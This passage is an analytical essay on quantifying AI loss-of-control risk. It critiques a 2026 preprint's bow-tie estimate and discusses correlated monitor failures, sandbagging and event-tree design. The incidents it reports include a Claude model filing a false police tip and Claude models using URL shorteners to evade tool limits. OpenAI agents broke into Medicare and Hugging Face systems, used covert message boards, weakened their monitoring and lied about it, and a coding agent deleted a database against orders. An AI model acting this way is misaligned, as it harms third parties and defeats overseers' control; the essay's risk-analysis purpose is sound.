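The 22 experts at the workshop did not settle whether numbers this uncertain are worth having. Jackson and colleagues argue that they are, because numbers let people compare an AI risk with a better-known one, judge how much a safeguard achieves, and see which uncertainty matters most. A company can also revise them when new evidence arrives. Murray and colleagues add that people can notice when a number is wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, somebody has to explain why, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage could be consistent with almost any outcome.

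The same workshop paper also gives strong reasons to distrust such models. A detailed model can seem more accurate than it is when its inputs are guesses, and a small change in one guess may overturn the conclusion. Most current models leave out the links between their parameters. Adding them would be hard, because ten parameters have 45 pairs that might be linked and nobody has the data to estimate them all. Analysts also include only some of the possible scenarios, so their total is at best a lower bound on the risk.

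The most serious objection is that nobody can yet check the results. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the AI catastrophes being modeled have not happened, and the analysis is meant to prevent them. Parts of a risk model are easier to test. In an uplift study, for example, researchers give some volunteers access to an AI model and measure how much better they do at a task than volunteers without it. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before such studies begin, which would test their method much better than agreement among experts does.

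Likelihood bands in place of exact figures make the uncertainty more visible, but they don't make the estimates underneath any better.

How much accuracy an analyst needs depends on the decision. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can disagree about the annual damage and still rank the safeguards in the same order. In the agent example, suppose the company knows only that the outside defences fail between 10 and 50 per cent of the time, and equally often whether the monitor or the staff failed first. The expected harm is then between 0.145 and 0.725 a year. Across that whole range, halving the monitor's misses prevents about twice as much harm as halving the staff's late responses, so the company can safely choose the monitor. But if it has promised to stay below 0.4 harms a year, it can't tell from this estimate whether it will keep the promise, because that requires the outside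 defences to fail less than about 28 per cent of the time.

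## Can the probability of losing control of AI be calculated?

A company can estimate the risk from one of its agents partly from tests and logs, but nobody has such records for a loss of control over advanced AI, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree in which six conditions, including the failure of containment, all had to hold before a catastrophe could happen. They left out the numbers because many were too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

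Ten years later, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues wrote in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) that quantification still failed at every stage. There is no established way to divide a loss of control into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of how inclined models are to misbehave are too immature to supply inputs for the calculation.

*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI*, a preprint published the same month, June 2026, calculated the probability anyway by combining a bow-tie, a fault tree, an event tree and a Monte Carlo simulation. It estimates a 12.8 per cent probability of losing control by 2070, with a 90 per cent interval from 11.3 to 14.4 per cent. The paper aims to add a structured model to a field that had mostly surveys and qualitative analyses. It uses a bow-tie because the method sets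 out causes and barriers openly, so other people can improve the model as evidence arrives. It also publishes every input, which makes the estimate unusually easy to check. The recalculations below are new and use only those inputs.

### Six threats and their barriers

Each threat has a probability of arising by 2070, and each preventive barrier has a probability of failure on demand. Multiplying a threat's probability by the failure probabilities of the barriers on its line gives the probability that the threat leads to a loss of control.

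| Threat | Probability (range) | Barriers and their failure probabilities | Path, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI repeatedly improves itself | 0.15 (0.10–0.20) | Containment 0.60; limits on computing power 0.40; scalable alignment 0.45 | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 0.18 (0.12–0.25) | Red teaming and audits 0.50; international governance 0.55; limits on computing power 0.40 | 2.0% |
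| AI only pretends to share human goals | 0.20 (0.15–0.30) | Corrigibility training 0.60; interpretability and monitoring 0.50; scalable alignment 0.45 | 2.7% |
| AI no longer accepts correction | 0.12 (0.08–0.18) | Oversight and value updates 0.55; interpretability and monitoring 0.50; scalable alignment 0.45 | 1.5% |
| AI defeats the shutdown mechanism | 0.14 (0.10–0.20) | Hardware failsafe 0.65; extra kill switches 0.60; limits on computing power 0.40 | 2.2% |
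| People misuse AI as a weapon | 0.10 (0.05–0.15) | Access control and licensing 0.45; international governance 0.55 | 2.5% |

Scalable alignment means training methods that should keep working as systems become more capable, and corrigibility is how readily a system accepts correction. The range for each barrier is the figure in the table plus or minus 0.10.

The probabilities of the six paths add up to 12.4 per cent. The simulation gives a slightly higher figure because four of the threat ranges extend further above their base values than below them. Replacing each base value with the average of its range gives a sum of 12.9 per cent, so the published figure follows from its inputs.

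The inputs may not be reliable. The table of inputs marks 16 of the 23 on this side of the diagram as wholly or partly inferred. For example, the 60 per cent failure rate for containment is based partly on role-playing exercises in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, discussed how a confined AI might persuade a human guard to release it. The range is inferred from how often the persuasion seemed to succeed.

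Several of the expert estimates close to the 12.8 per cent result also went into the model, so the match is less reassuring than the paper suggests. The paper uses the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI to support its failure rate for scalable alignment, and again as a benchmark for the result. Ord was also estimating the chance of a catastrophe, which is a different event from a loss of control.

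### Why the interval is so narrow

The model gives 4.3 per cent with every input at its low end and 30.1 per cent with every input at its high end. The published interval covers only 3.1 percentage points of that range, but the paper takes the narrow interval as a sign of robustness, at least under its own assumptions.

The published interval is narrow because the simulation draws each of the 23 inputs independently, so in almost every run the high and low draws largely cancel out. The chance that all 23 fall in the upper half of their distributions is about one in 8.4 million. Repeating the calculation with independent draws gives an interval of roughly 11 to 15 per cent, a little wider than the published one.

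Drawing the inputs independently assumes that an error in one reveals nothing about the others. Most of the inputs come from the same few books, surveys and reports, and a source that is too optimistic about containment may well be too optimistic about monitoring. If all the inputs rise and fall together, the same ranges give a 90 per cent interval from 6.4 to 23.5 per cent. The right interval for these inputs is probably somewhere between this one and the narrower one from independent draws, but no evidence supports choosing the narrower one.

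The preprint's interval also doesn't cover the full range of its own sensitivity analysis. Changing only the six threat probabilities, from all low values to all high values, raises the result from 8.2 to 17.9 per cent.

Even a wider interval would cover only one kind of uncertainty. NRC guidance on reactor risk distinguishes parameter uncertainty (the numbers may be wrong), model uncertainty (the structure may be wrong) and completeness uncertainty (something may be missing). The simulation varies the numbers but keeps the same six threats and the same way of combining them.

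### What the severity score measures

The right side of the bow-tie has six consequences, each with a severity from 0 to 10 and two or three mitigating barriers. The probability of each consequence once people have lost control is the product of its barriers' failure probabilities.

| Consequence | Severity | Probability, given loss of control (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse of infrastructure | 8 | 0.225 |
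| Social and economic breakdown | 7 | 0.275 |
| Shortages of essential resources | 8 | 0.225 |
| Lock-in of non-human values | 9 | 0.390 |
| Human marginalisation, disempowerment or extinction | 10 | 0.228 |
| Worldwide cascade of failures | 10 | 0.275 |

The consequence side of the bow-tie is called an event tree, but its probabilities add up to about 1.62 instead of 1. The consequences can occur together, so weighting each severity by its probability and adding the results doesn't give an average outcome. The total is about 14, on a scale that stops at 10.

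The preprint reports an expected severity of 1.85, which is roughly 14 multiplied by the probability of losing control. The formula in its methods section includes this probability, but the abstract presents 1.85 as the severity once control is lost and concludes that mitigation is effective in most scenarios.

The score is low mainly because loss of control is fairly unlikely in the model. If every mitigating barrier always failed, so that all six consequences followed each loss of control, the same formula would still give only about 6.5, which is below the score of even the mildest consequence on the list.

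A proper conditional score is much higher than the published one. If the consequences are independent, at least one follows a loss of control 85 per cent of the time, and the worst one to occur has an average severity of 7.9, counting zero when none occurs. If they overlap as much as their probabilities permit, the average is 3.8, still twice the published score. The mitigating barriers reduce harm in this model, but only because each was assumed to work between 30 and 55 per cent of the time, so the result is not evidence for that assumption.

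### Faults in the diagram

The fifth threat, a defeated off switch, is the failure of a barrier, so it belongs under the shutdown barrier as a degradation factor. Barrett and Baum avoided this mistake by making the failure of containment one of several conditions that must all hold. In the preprint, the defeated off switch contributes 2.2 of the 12.4 percentage points by itself, while the lines for power-seeking and deceptive AI have no shutdown barrier.

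Some entries are on the wrong side of the top event or on both sides. Human overrides are wrongly listed among the mitigating barriers, as they are in Touzet and colleagues' sketch. The lock-in of an AI's values is listed both as part of the fourth threat and as a consequence.

Adding the probabilities of the six paths is correct only if no two threats can both lead to a loss of control, which the paper assumes. But an AI that seeks power could easily also pretend to share human goals. The high ends of the six threat ranges also add up to 1.28, while the probabilities of mutually exclusive events cannot add up to more than 1. Treating the paths as independent would lower the total only to 11.8 per cent, so the faulty assumption has little effect on the result.

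The repeated barriers matter more. The 17 barrier entries on the left describe only 11 different barriers, because limits on computing power and scalable alignment each appear three times, and governance and monitoring each appear twice. A fault tree would include each barrier once and connect it to every threat it affects. If limits on computing power fail, they fail for three threats at once, and the model's total is about 21 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent if they hold. The 12.4 per cent is an average of these two totals, neither of which is inside the published interval.

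### Why AI barriers may fail together

The authors acknowledge that treating the barriers as independent may underestimate the risk. On the line for deceptive AI, three barriers with failure probabilities of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45 all fail 13.5 per cent of the time if they are independent, but 45 per cent of the time if their failures overlap as much as possible. Assuming maximum overlap on every line raises the total from 12.4 to 37.7 per cent without changing any input. That is higher than the 30.1 per cent that results from setting every input to its worst value.

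Complete overlap between barriers is an extreme case. A hardware switch and an international treaty have little in common, and people may strengthen one barrier after seeing another fail. But there are good reasons to expect AI barriers to be linked, and the beta-factor model, which engineers use for near-identical machines, does not cover most of them.

First, one capable system may be able to defeat several barriers. An AI that is good at finding weaknesses in software might use the same skill to leave its container, alter its logs and disable an off switch, whereas a pump doesn't get better at breaking a valve. Jackson and colleagues expect capabilities to rise together, so a model that is useful for writing malicious software is probably also useful for avoiding detection. They think it is rarely justified to assume that parameters are independent. The failure probabilities in the bow-tie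 therefore all depend on the AI's ability, which the bow-tie does not include as a variable.

Methods for aligning AI can also share weaknesses because they rely on similar training. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether seven alignment techniques might fail under each of seven conditions. Three techniques that are cheap to add to current models train them on human feedback, on AI feedback, or on supervision from a weaker system. All three could fail if a model learned early to feign good behaviour, if judging its answers were not much easier than producing them, or if it generalised from its training in a dangerous way. Training on human feedback could also fail once a model's abilities far exceeded people's, and the other two could fail if capabilities jumped suddenly. Techniques with fewer of these weaknesses tended to be more expensive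 or reduce performance more. The comparison is theoretical and Dung and Mai call it exploratory, so it cannot provide a correlation for the bow-tie. It does suggest that "corrigibility training" and "scalable alignment" are poor candidates for independent boxes on the same line.

For monitors, there are measurements. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine AI models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli converted the average correlation between the models' errors, φ, into an effective number of independent votes:

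n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 models and φ = 0.391, n is about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above about 2.6. The comparable figure for human annotators was 5.8. These were language questions on which people often disagree too, so monitors that look for sabotage might be more correlated or less correlated than these models.

The evidence is mixed on whether a company can solve the problem by buying its monitor from a different developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more similar among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models generally. In a study of models judging other models' answers, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines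 AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more alike as their capabilities improve. If that continues, a failure rate for two monitors measured on today's models would be too low for their successors, unless each monitor improves enough to compensate.

Weak testing can make every estimate too low at once. Testers may not try hard enough to bring out what a model can do, or the model may deliberately perform badly (sandbagging). Murray and colleagues call this a "massive common cause of underestimation", and expect its probability to outweigh any other parameter once a risk model includes it. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a one-in-ten chance that the tests are seriously misleading, and that in this case every preventive barrier fails nine times in ten. The bow-tie's total would be about 66 per cent if the tests were misleading, and 17.8 per cent averaged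 over both possibilities. Including this possibility therefore changes the estimate by more than the width of the published interval.

### What a sound estimate would need

A better version would start with a narrower top event. Carlucci and colleagues offer a usable starting point for AI systems used inside a company: people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt a system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. An analyst could choose one kind of change and one time limit, then check whether the event had happened. Loss of control also comes in degrees, which a single yes-or-no event doesn't capture.

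The analyst would then connect each barrier to every threat it affects and estimate how often it fails after the others have failed. Where no direct data exist, Murray and colleagues suggest giving linked events a common parent in a Bayesian network. For the bow-tie, one parent could be the AI's capability and another the quality of the tests. The analyst would also need to redefine the consequences as mutually exclusive end states, including one in which people regain control without serious harm. Each simulation run would sample related inputs jointly, and the report would give results for several model structures and several sets of numbers.

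Jackson and colleagues also recommend that modellers record the evidence and confidence behind each assumption, so that they know which figures to revise when a new model or incident appears. This would be especially useful here, where an inferred failure rate is currently treated the same as one with a direct source. None of these changes would supply the missing history, so a well-structured model filled with poor guesses could still give a poor answer.

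The preprint is more useful for comparing inputs than for the total probability it calculates. In its comparison, the threat probabilities mattered most and scalable alignment came second. But the comparison varied all six threats as one group and the barriers in several small groups, and it left out limits on computing power. Including those limits and treating the barriers as one group changes the order.

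| Inputs changed, with the rest at base values | All at low end | All at high end |
|---|---|---|
| All preventive barriers | 6.6% | 20.8% |
| All threat probabilities | 8.2% | 18.0% |
| Limits on computing power | 11.0% | 13.9% |
| Scalable alignment | 11.2% | 13.7% |
| International governance | 11.6% | 13.3% |
| Shutdown mechanisms | 11.8% | 13.2% |
| Access control and licensing | 11.9% | 13.0% |

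This order depends partly on how the diagram was drawn. Scalable alignment and limits on computing power rank high among the individual barriers largely because each appears under three threats. Another analyst might have placed them differently, so the last five rows are a poor basis for dividing a research budget. The assumption that the barriers fail independently affects the result more than any row does, so a researcher who wanted to improve the estimate should first test whether one AI system can get past two barriers on the same task.

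## What is lost when every branch is success or failure?

In the bow-tie behind the 12.8 per cent estimate, every barrier either holds or fails, and loss of control either happens or doesn't. Analysts usually draw event trees the same way. Touzet and colleagues list "binary branching for success/failure states" among the method's distinctive features, and their phishing tree consists of three yes-or-no questions.

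Many responses to an accident are partial, delayed or mixed, but a two-way branch point counts each one as either a success or a failure. The rest of the path then follows as if the response had fully succeeded or fully failed. For example, an alarm that reaches the staff after ten minutes is treated as either an immediate alarm or no alarm at all.

A branch that records only success or failure can leave out important information in five cases. A barrier may work only in part, work too late, or work for a while and then stop. The response may itself cause harm. Or the barrier may have to work many times in a row, although the tree gives it only one branch point. The incidents of 2026 and a road accident from 2023 include examples of all five cases, which require different changes to the tree.

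### Partial success

According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was taking a test on 18 July 2026 that required it to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model invented a sighting and submitted it.

Anthropic's instructions to the model were a kind of barrier. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) explains that they ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Whether the instructions "worked" therefore depends on which action the analyst is assessing.

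Further along the path, according to the police, the tip ended up as spam and nobody passed it on for investigation. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) adds that the tip itself entered police records and only the notification email went to spam. Either way, the spam filter kept an invented witness out of a murder inquiry, but it also made it less likely that anyone at the department would notice an AI system filing false reports. If the branch point covered only whether detectives had acted on the tip, the event tree would record a clean success.

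Some Claude models used URL shorteners, services that replace a web address with a shorter one, to get around limits in the tool that fetched pages for them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists this as one of four kinds of unintended action and says that all four had minimal real-world impact. A limit like this may be completely reliable against ordinary addresses and useless against shortened ones. In that case, if a tenth of requests use a shortener, a failure rate of 10 per cent is correct on average but wrong for every request. It would be better to split the tree by type of request before the barrier.

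Some partial successes still fit a success-or-failure branch. Anthropic's first search for cases of unauthorised access found three of the four. The search as a whole was a partial success, but if the initiating event is a single case of unauthorised access, the search either found that case or missed it. The probability of success on that branch is then three in four, though four cases are too few for a good estimate.

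### Late success

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released by the Australian government to reconstruct what followed.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
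| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has a record of the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |

The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and nine days passed before the news reached the office of Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. He thought OpenAI had taken far too long to disclose the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). OpenAI later apologised for both the breach and its response (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026).

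Suppose an analyst had drawn a tree with three questions. Does OpenAI detect the breach? Does it tell the agency? Does the agency find the weakness? The answer to all three is yes, so the incident would reach the same end state as one that OpenAI had detected and reported in an afternoon.

To include time, the analyst has to decide what each response must be in time to prevent. The agent was in the portal between about four and five in the morning, so a review 54 days later was too late to stop it. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. But somebody else could have found the same weakness during the following 88 days, and the notification email may still have come soon enough to prevent that. The two harms therefore need separate branch points with separate deadlines.

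Anthropic found the false police tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay unacceptable. In an event tree that branches only on whether the company finds the tip, this late discovery would also count as a success.

### Success that doesn't last

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had been using pages on a small German programming wiki as a message board, and that they tried to continue elsewhere after moderators began deleting the pages. In October 2026, OpenAI also described agents that had weakened their own monitoring, and said one of them had falsely denied it.

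A path through an event tree ends when it reaches "contained", even if the containment fails a week later. In the worked example of the company testing an AI agent, the outside system's defences contain about one unauthorised action a year. If one in five of those containments later fails, uncontained harm rises from 0.435 to 0.638 cases a year, an increase of almost half. The tree needs another branch point for whether the containment lasts until somebody has removed the cause.

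Monitoring that an agent can weaken is harder to include. A company may correctly measure that its monitor misses one action in ten, but that rate applies only while the monitor is working normally. If the agent's third action weakens the monitor, the monitor is more likely to miss the fourth. The analyst could account for a single change by adding an earlier branch point for whether the agent has weakened the monitor, then giving later branch points different probabilities in each case. But if staff can restore the monitor and the agent can weaken it again, the number of paths has no natural limit.

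### When the response does the harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi also hit her, then stopped. According to Cruise's recall report to the US road safety regulator, the taxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles so that the software would keep them stationary after such a collision.

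An event tree for this car might well have included the question "After a collision, does the car pull over safely?" For many collisions that is a sensible barrier, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause a second accident. In San Francisco, however, the car would have been safer if it had failed to move. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, criticised the car's behaviour after the collision as overly aggressive automation that made a bad situation worse.

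The tree needs an earlier branch for whether anybody is under or against the car, because that determines which response is safe. It also needs a branch for whether the software detects this correctly, since the Cruise car acted on a wrong result. Adding a middle branch for "pulls over partly" would not capture either distinction.

Podder and colleagues, who showed that a response to a fault can let an attacker in, offer a partial general treatment. Earlier models of attacks on industrial plants treat a safety response as the end of the sequence, although the response may put a machine into maintenance mode or connect it to a diagnostic network. Podder and colleagues combined attack graphs, which show the steps an intruder can take, with fault trees and event trees, and used a planning program to search all three for routes. In their simulated chemical plant, the program found no route to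 the critical failure using only the attack graph and fault tree. It found one when the safety responses were included as steps with their own effects, and the team then confirmed that route on a working test network.

This is good evidence that a response can start a chain of events as well as end one, but it doesn't cover harmful responses in general. In Podder and colleagues' model, an attacker has to exploit the response, whereas the Cruise car's response caused harm without an attacker. The search also shows only whether a route exists, not how likely anyone is to follow it.

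An AI company can have the same problem without an attacker. Suppose an agent is moving an outside organisation's records from one server to another when staff halt the run. If the agent has deleted the originals but not finished the copies, the halt has made things worse, but it would still appear in the tree as the best possible outcome. The company could avoid this by testing what state a halt leaves behind, as well as how quickly it works.

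### One barrier, many demands

Before the agent broke into the Medicare portal, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. An event tree for that first attempt would end in success, even though the agent then went on to the next target.

Repetition can also help the defenders, because it gives them several chances to notice a problem. OpenAI had more than one warning before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. A month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI later acknowledged that early signals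 "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Fortune (2026).

The outside defences in the worked example fail with probability 0.3. If failures are independent across targets, an agent that tries five targets with similar defences gets through at least one with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83.

But the attempts may not be independent. Khlaaf (2023) pointed out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that hardware parts fail at random and at measurable rates, while software failures are systematic. A flaw in a program's design causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur. If all five targets run the same software and the agent does the same thing each time, either all five attempts succeed or none does, and the probability of at least one success stays at 0.3. That probability would be closer to 0.83 if the agent varied its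 method, and it could be higher than 0.83 if the agent learned from each failure.

Khlaaf concluded that techniques developed for hardware, including fault trees, are unsuitable for AI systems. The example doesn't require so broad a conclusion, because 0.3 can still be a reasonable estimate of how often the conditions for a failure occur. But it can't be applied to each new attempt independently of the earlier ones. Similarly, if the people on call dismissed one alert because a message board looked harmless, they will probably dismiss the next one for the same reason.

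The simplest way to represent repeated attempts is to make each one a separate initiating event, so that an agent that tries five systems counts five times. This gives the right expected number of harms if each attempt's probabilities are right. But it doesn't show that the five attempts came from one agent, or that stopping the agent right after the first would have prevented the other four.

### What a late alarm costs

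The size of the error depends on the case, but we can calculate it for the worked example. Suppose the company checks the timing of its alarms and finds that some of the 90 per cent it had counted as successful came late. The monitor raises a timely alarm for 70 per cent of unauthorised actions, a late one for 20 per cent and none for 10 per cent. Staff halt the run with probability 0.95 after either kind of alarm, but after a late one, some damage has already occurred by the time they do. If nobody halts the run, the outside defences contain the action with probability 0.7, as before.

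The company also assigns each outcome a cost in thousands of dollars: 1 for a run halted in time, 20 for a run halted late, 5 for an action that the outside defences contain, and 100 for uncontained harm. When nobody halts the run, the average loss is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 100 = 33.5.

| Alarm | Probability | Average loss after it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| In time | 0.7 | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 33.5 = 2.625 | 1.84 |
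| Late | 0.2 | 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 33.5 = 20.675 | 4.14 |
| Never | 0.1 | 33.5 | 3.35 |

The expected loss is $9,320 per unauthorised action, or about $93,000 a year at ten such actions a year. Late alarms account for more of this loss than missing alarms do.

With a two-way branch, the company has to count late alarms as either successes or failures. If it counts them as successes, the expected loss falls to 5.71, because it is assigning a late halt the same loss as a prompt one. If it counts them as failures, the expected loss rises to 11.89, because it is assuming that staff who receive a late alarm do nothing. The second figure is about twice the first, even though the monitor performs the same in both cases.

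It also changes what the company would buy. Making every late alarm prompt would save 3.61 per action, while giving a prompt alarm for every action the monitor now misses would save 3.09, so speed is worth slightly more than coverage. In the tree that counts late alarms as successes, extra speed has no value, so a manager who relied on that tree would never pay for it. In the tree that counts them as failures, the value of speed comes out at 6.18, which is far too high.

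The error from merging two outcomes is the probability of the reclassified outcome times the difference between its average loss and the loss the tree assigns to it. When late alarms are counted as successes, the error is 0.2 × (20.675 − 2.625) = 3.61. The error is negligible if the middle outcome is rare, or if its average loss is about the same as that of the outcome it is merged with.

An analyst who doesn't know whether to classify an outcome as success or failure can calculate the tree both ways. If the average loss after a late alarm lies between the losses after a prompt alarm and after none, the true expected loss lies between the two results, here 5.71 and 11.89. A response that does harm of its own can push the expected loss outside this range. For example, if a late halt leaves the outside system half-changed and causes a loss of 60 instead of 20, the expected loss is 16.92.

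### Was control lost, yes or no?

Loss of control over advanced AI is especially hard to reduce to a single yes or no. The EU's code of practice describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, a large expert review, also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, show that the same event can meet one definition but not the other. In one example, a coding agent deleted a company's live database after being told not to change anything. Read literally, the code's definition covers this because nobody was reliably directing the agent, but the report's definition does not because people regained control easily.

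Stix and colleagues propose degrees of loss of control instead of success or failure. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 concrete enough to estimate their economic damage. They graded these by severity (how many people the event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt).

| Degree | Meaning | Approximate damage | Scenarios |
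|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, easy to contain | Below $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | From $1.4 billion up to existential catastrophe | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent, such as human extinction | About $550 trillion | 4 |

The lower boundary comes from a US government threshold for events of national importance, adjusted for inflation. Stix and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for the two higher degrees, so the deleted database counts as a deviation. They intend all the boundaries to be approximate.

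The 12 scenarios range from about $30 billion to $550 trillion in damage, a factor of more than 18,000. A bow-tie with "loss of control" as a yes-or-no top event gives one probability for that whole range. The preprint's 12.8 per cent could be the chance of a very expensive accident or the chance of extinction, which would call for very different policies. The preprint's diagram separates several consequences on the right, but its barriers on the left are the same for a brief loss of control as for a permanent one.

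Stix and colleagues grade scenarios by severity and persistence, but they use the same economic figure for both because the scenarios seldom give enough detail to estimate persistence separately. Each scenario's severity therefore equals its persistence, so the grading can't represent an agent that is very hard to remove but does little damage, or one that does enormous damage in a minute and then stops. They accept that economic damage may not be the best measure and invite others to improve on it.

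Their definition of persistence is more useful for an event tree than the single score. It covers both how hard it is to prevent the AI system from taking further harmful actions and how hard it is to interrupt the harmful process already under way, and each can be a separate branch point. If an AI system helps to release a virus, people may switch the system off within an hour while the epidemic continues for years. Or they may repair a power grid quickly but be unable to keep the system from attacking it again. A tree that branches only on whether people regain control would group these cases with outcomes that need different emergency plans.

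Adding branches won't help with what Stix and colleagues call a "creeping problem". People may lose control of an AI system gradually, through many small extensions of what it is allowed to do, so that nobody can say on which day they lost it. An event tree has to start from an event, and the best substitute may be a regular test, such as a monthly drill in which operators try to stop the system and restore an earlier version. A failed drill has a date and a definite result, so the tree can start there even if the decline behind it was gradual.

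### The case for two branches

Two-way branching can still represent any fixed number of outcomes through a series of yes-or-no questions. In the example, the analyst can first ask whether there was an alarm, with probability 0.9, and if so, whether it came in time, with probability 7/9. This gives probabilities of 0.7 for a timely alarm, 0.2 for a late one and 0.1 for no alarm, and the expected loss is again exactly 9.32. Each additional outcome needs one more question. The earlier calculation was wrong because it left out a question, which can also happen in a tree with three-way branches.

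A two-way tree with a single question can still give the right total if the company sets the costs correctly. Of the runs that staff halt, seven in nine cost 1 and two in nine cost 20, an average of 5.22. Using this average for every halted run also gives a total of 9.32. But the average is correct only for the present mixture. If the company buys a faster monitor, it has to recalculate the average, and the tree doesn't show that this is necessary.

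For many decisions, the extra detail makes no difference. If the company cares only about how often uncontained harm occurs, the frequency is 0.435 times a year whether or not the tree separates prompt alarms from late ones, since staff are equally likely to halt the run after either. If a contract requires notice of a breach within 72 hours, the branch should split at 72 hours, even though 71 hours and 73 hours are nearly the same. Choosing a cutoff for one purpose and then using the tree for another is a mistake.

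Coarse branches are also easier to estimate. Murray and colleagues explain that specialists can often judge a broad question, such as whether a state's hackers would get into a network at all, from general experience. Once the analyst divides that question into particular methods, the list will leave out some real possibilities. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for the same narrow step, so their combined answers may not describe any possible attack. However, finer steps show which part of the process contributes most to the risk and where a defence would help most.

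Some paths also have very little data. In the example, a late alarm followed by a failure to halt the run has a probability of 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. At ten unauthorised actions a year, the company would see this combination about once a decade, too rarely to learn from its own records whether the outside defences perform differently in that case. The size of the tree is another practical limit, since ten barriers give up to 1,024 paths with two outcomes each and up to 59,049 with three.

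Murray and colleagues advise against dividing a step when the choice of parts would introduce more error than it removes, which is typical when there are data on the result of a step but not on how it came about. This advice is sensible, and it does not rule out separating late alarms from prompt ones. A monitor's log normally records the time of each alarm, so the company can tell them apart without guessing.

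Their rule against steps that could send an attack down different paths is a bigger problem. The rule is reasonable for an attack that must succeed at every stage, since only one path ends in harm. But it leaves out the agent that fails at one Australian agency and turns to another, and the attack that defenders detect halfway through and only partly contain. Murray and colleagues can allow for some of this elsewhere in their formula, by counting the second target as another attempt or by raising the average damage. The totals may then be right, but a defender still can't use the model to work out what to do after the first barrier has failed, which is when a company most needs a plan.

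The objection therefore holds against trees that use success and failure by habit, but it is weak against event trees in general. Most of the 2026 incidents would fit into a tree with a few more yes-or-no questions about time, who or what is still exposed, and the state a response leaves behind. The exceptions are sequences that can repeat or reverse without a fixed limit, such as an agent and its overseers repeatedly undoing each other's work. No finite set of questions can cover these sequences, so methods that follow several states over time suit them better.

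In all other cases, a company can find out whether a doubtful branch matters by calculating the tree twice, counting the middle outcome first as a success and then as a failure. If the company would accept an expected loss of up to 15 per action, both versions of the worked example meet the limit. It can then leave the branch as it is, provided it has checked that a late halt does no extra harm. If the limit is 10, only one version meets it, and the company should go back to its logs and separate the late alarms.

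## What can replace two-way branching?

A company that finds its late alarms matter can give one branch point three outcomes (on time, late or never) without changing the rest of the tree. This is the smallest change, and it is often enough. Other problems need a curve of losses instead of a single loss figure, a graph instead of a tree, or a simulation of when events happen. Most of these require extra estimates, which are scarce for AI.

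### More outcomes at each branch point

An eruption can be a slow stream of lava or an explosion that buries a town, so volcanologists have little use for a tree that branches only on whether a volcano erupts. They have used more detailed trees in emergencies, including those at Mount St. Helens and Pinatubo. *Constructing event trees for volcanic crises* (Newhall and Hoblitt, 2002) describes a general version with nine steps, from the first signs of unrest to the death of a particular person. It sorts eruptions into four classes by explosive size, and later steps divide the surroundings into eight compass sectors and five ranges of distance.

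Their worked example calculates the risk from a moderately large eruption to Juan, who lives 10 km north of an imaginary volcano that has become restless. The figures for the largest class are also theirs, at the low end where they give a range, except the 0.9 for a pyroclastic flow (a fast avalanche of hot gas and rock), which comes from the smaller eruption.

| Step | Moderately large eruption | Largest class |
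|---|---|---|
| Rising magma is causing the unrest | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The magma erupts | 0.5 | 0.5 |
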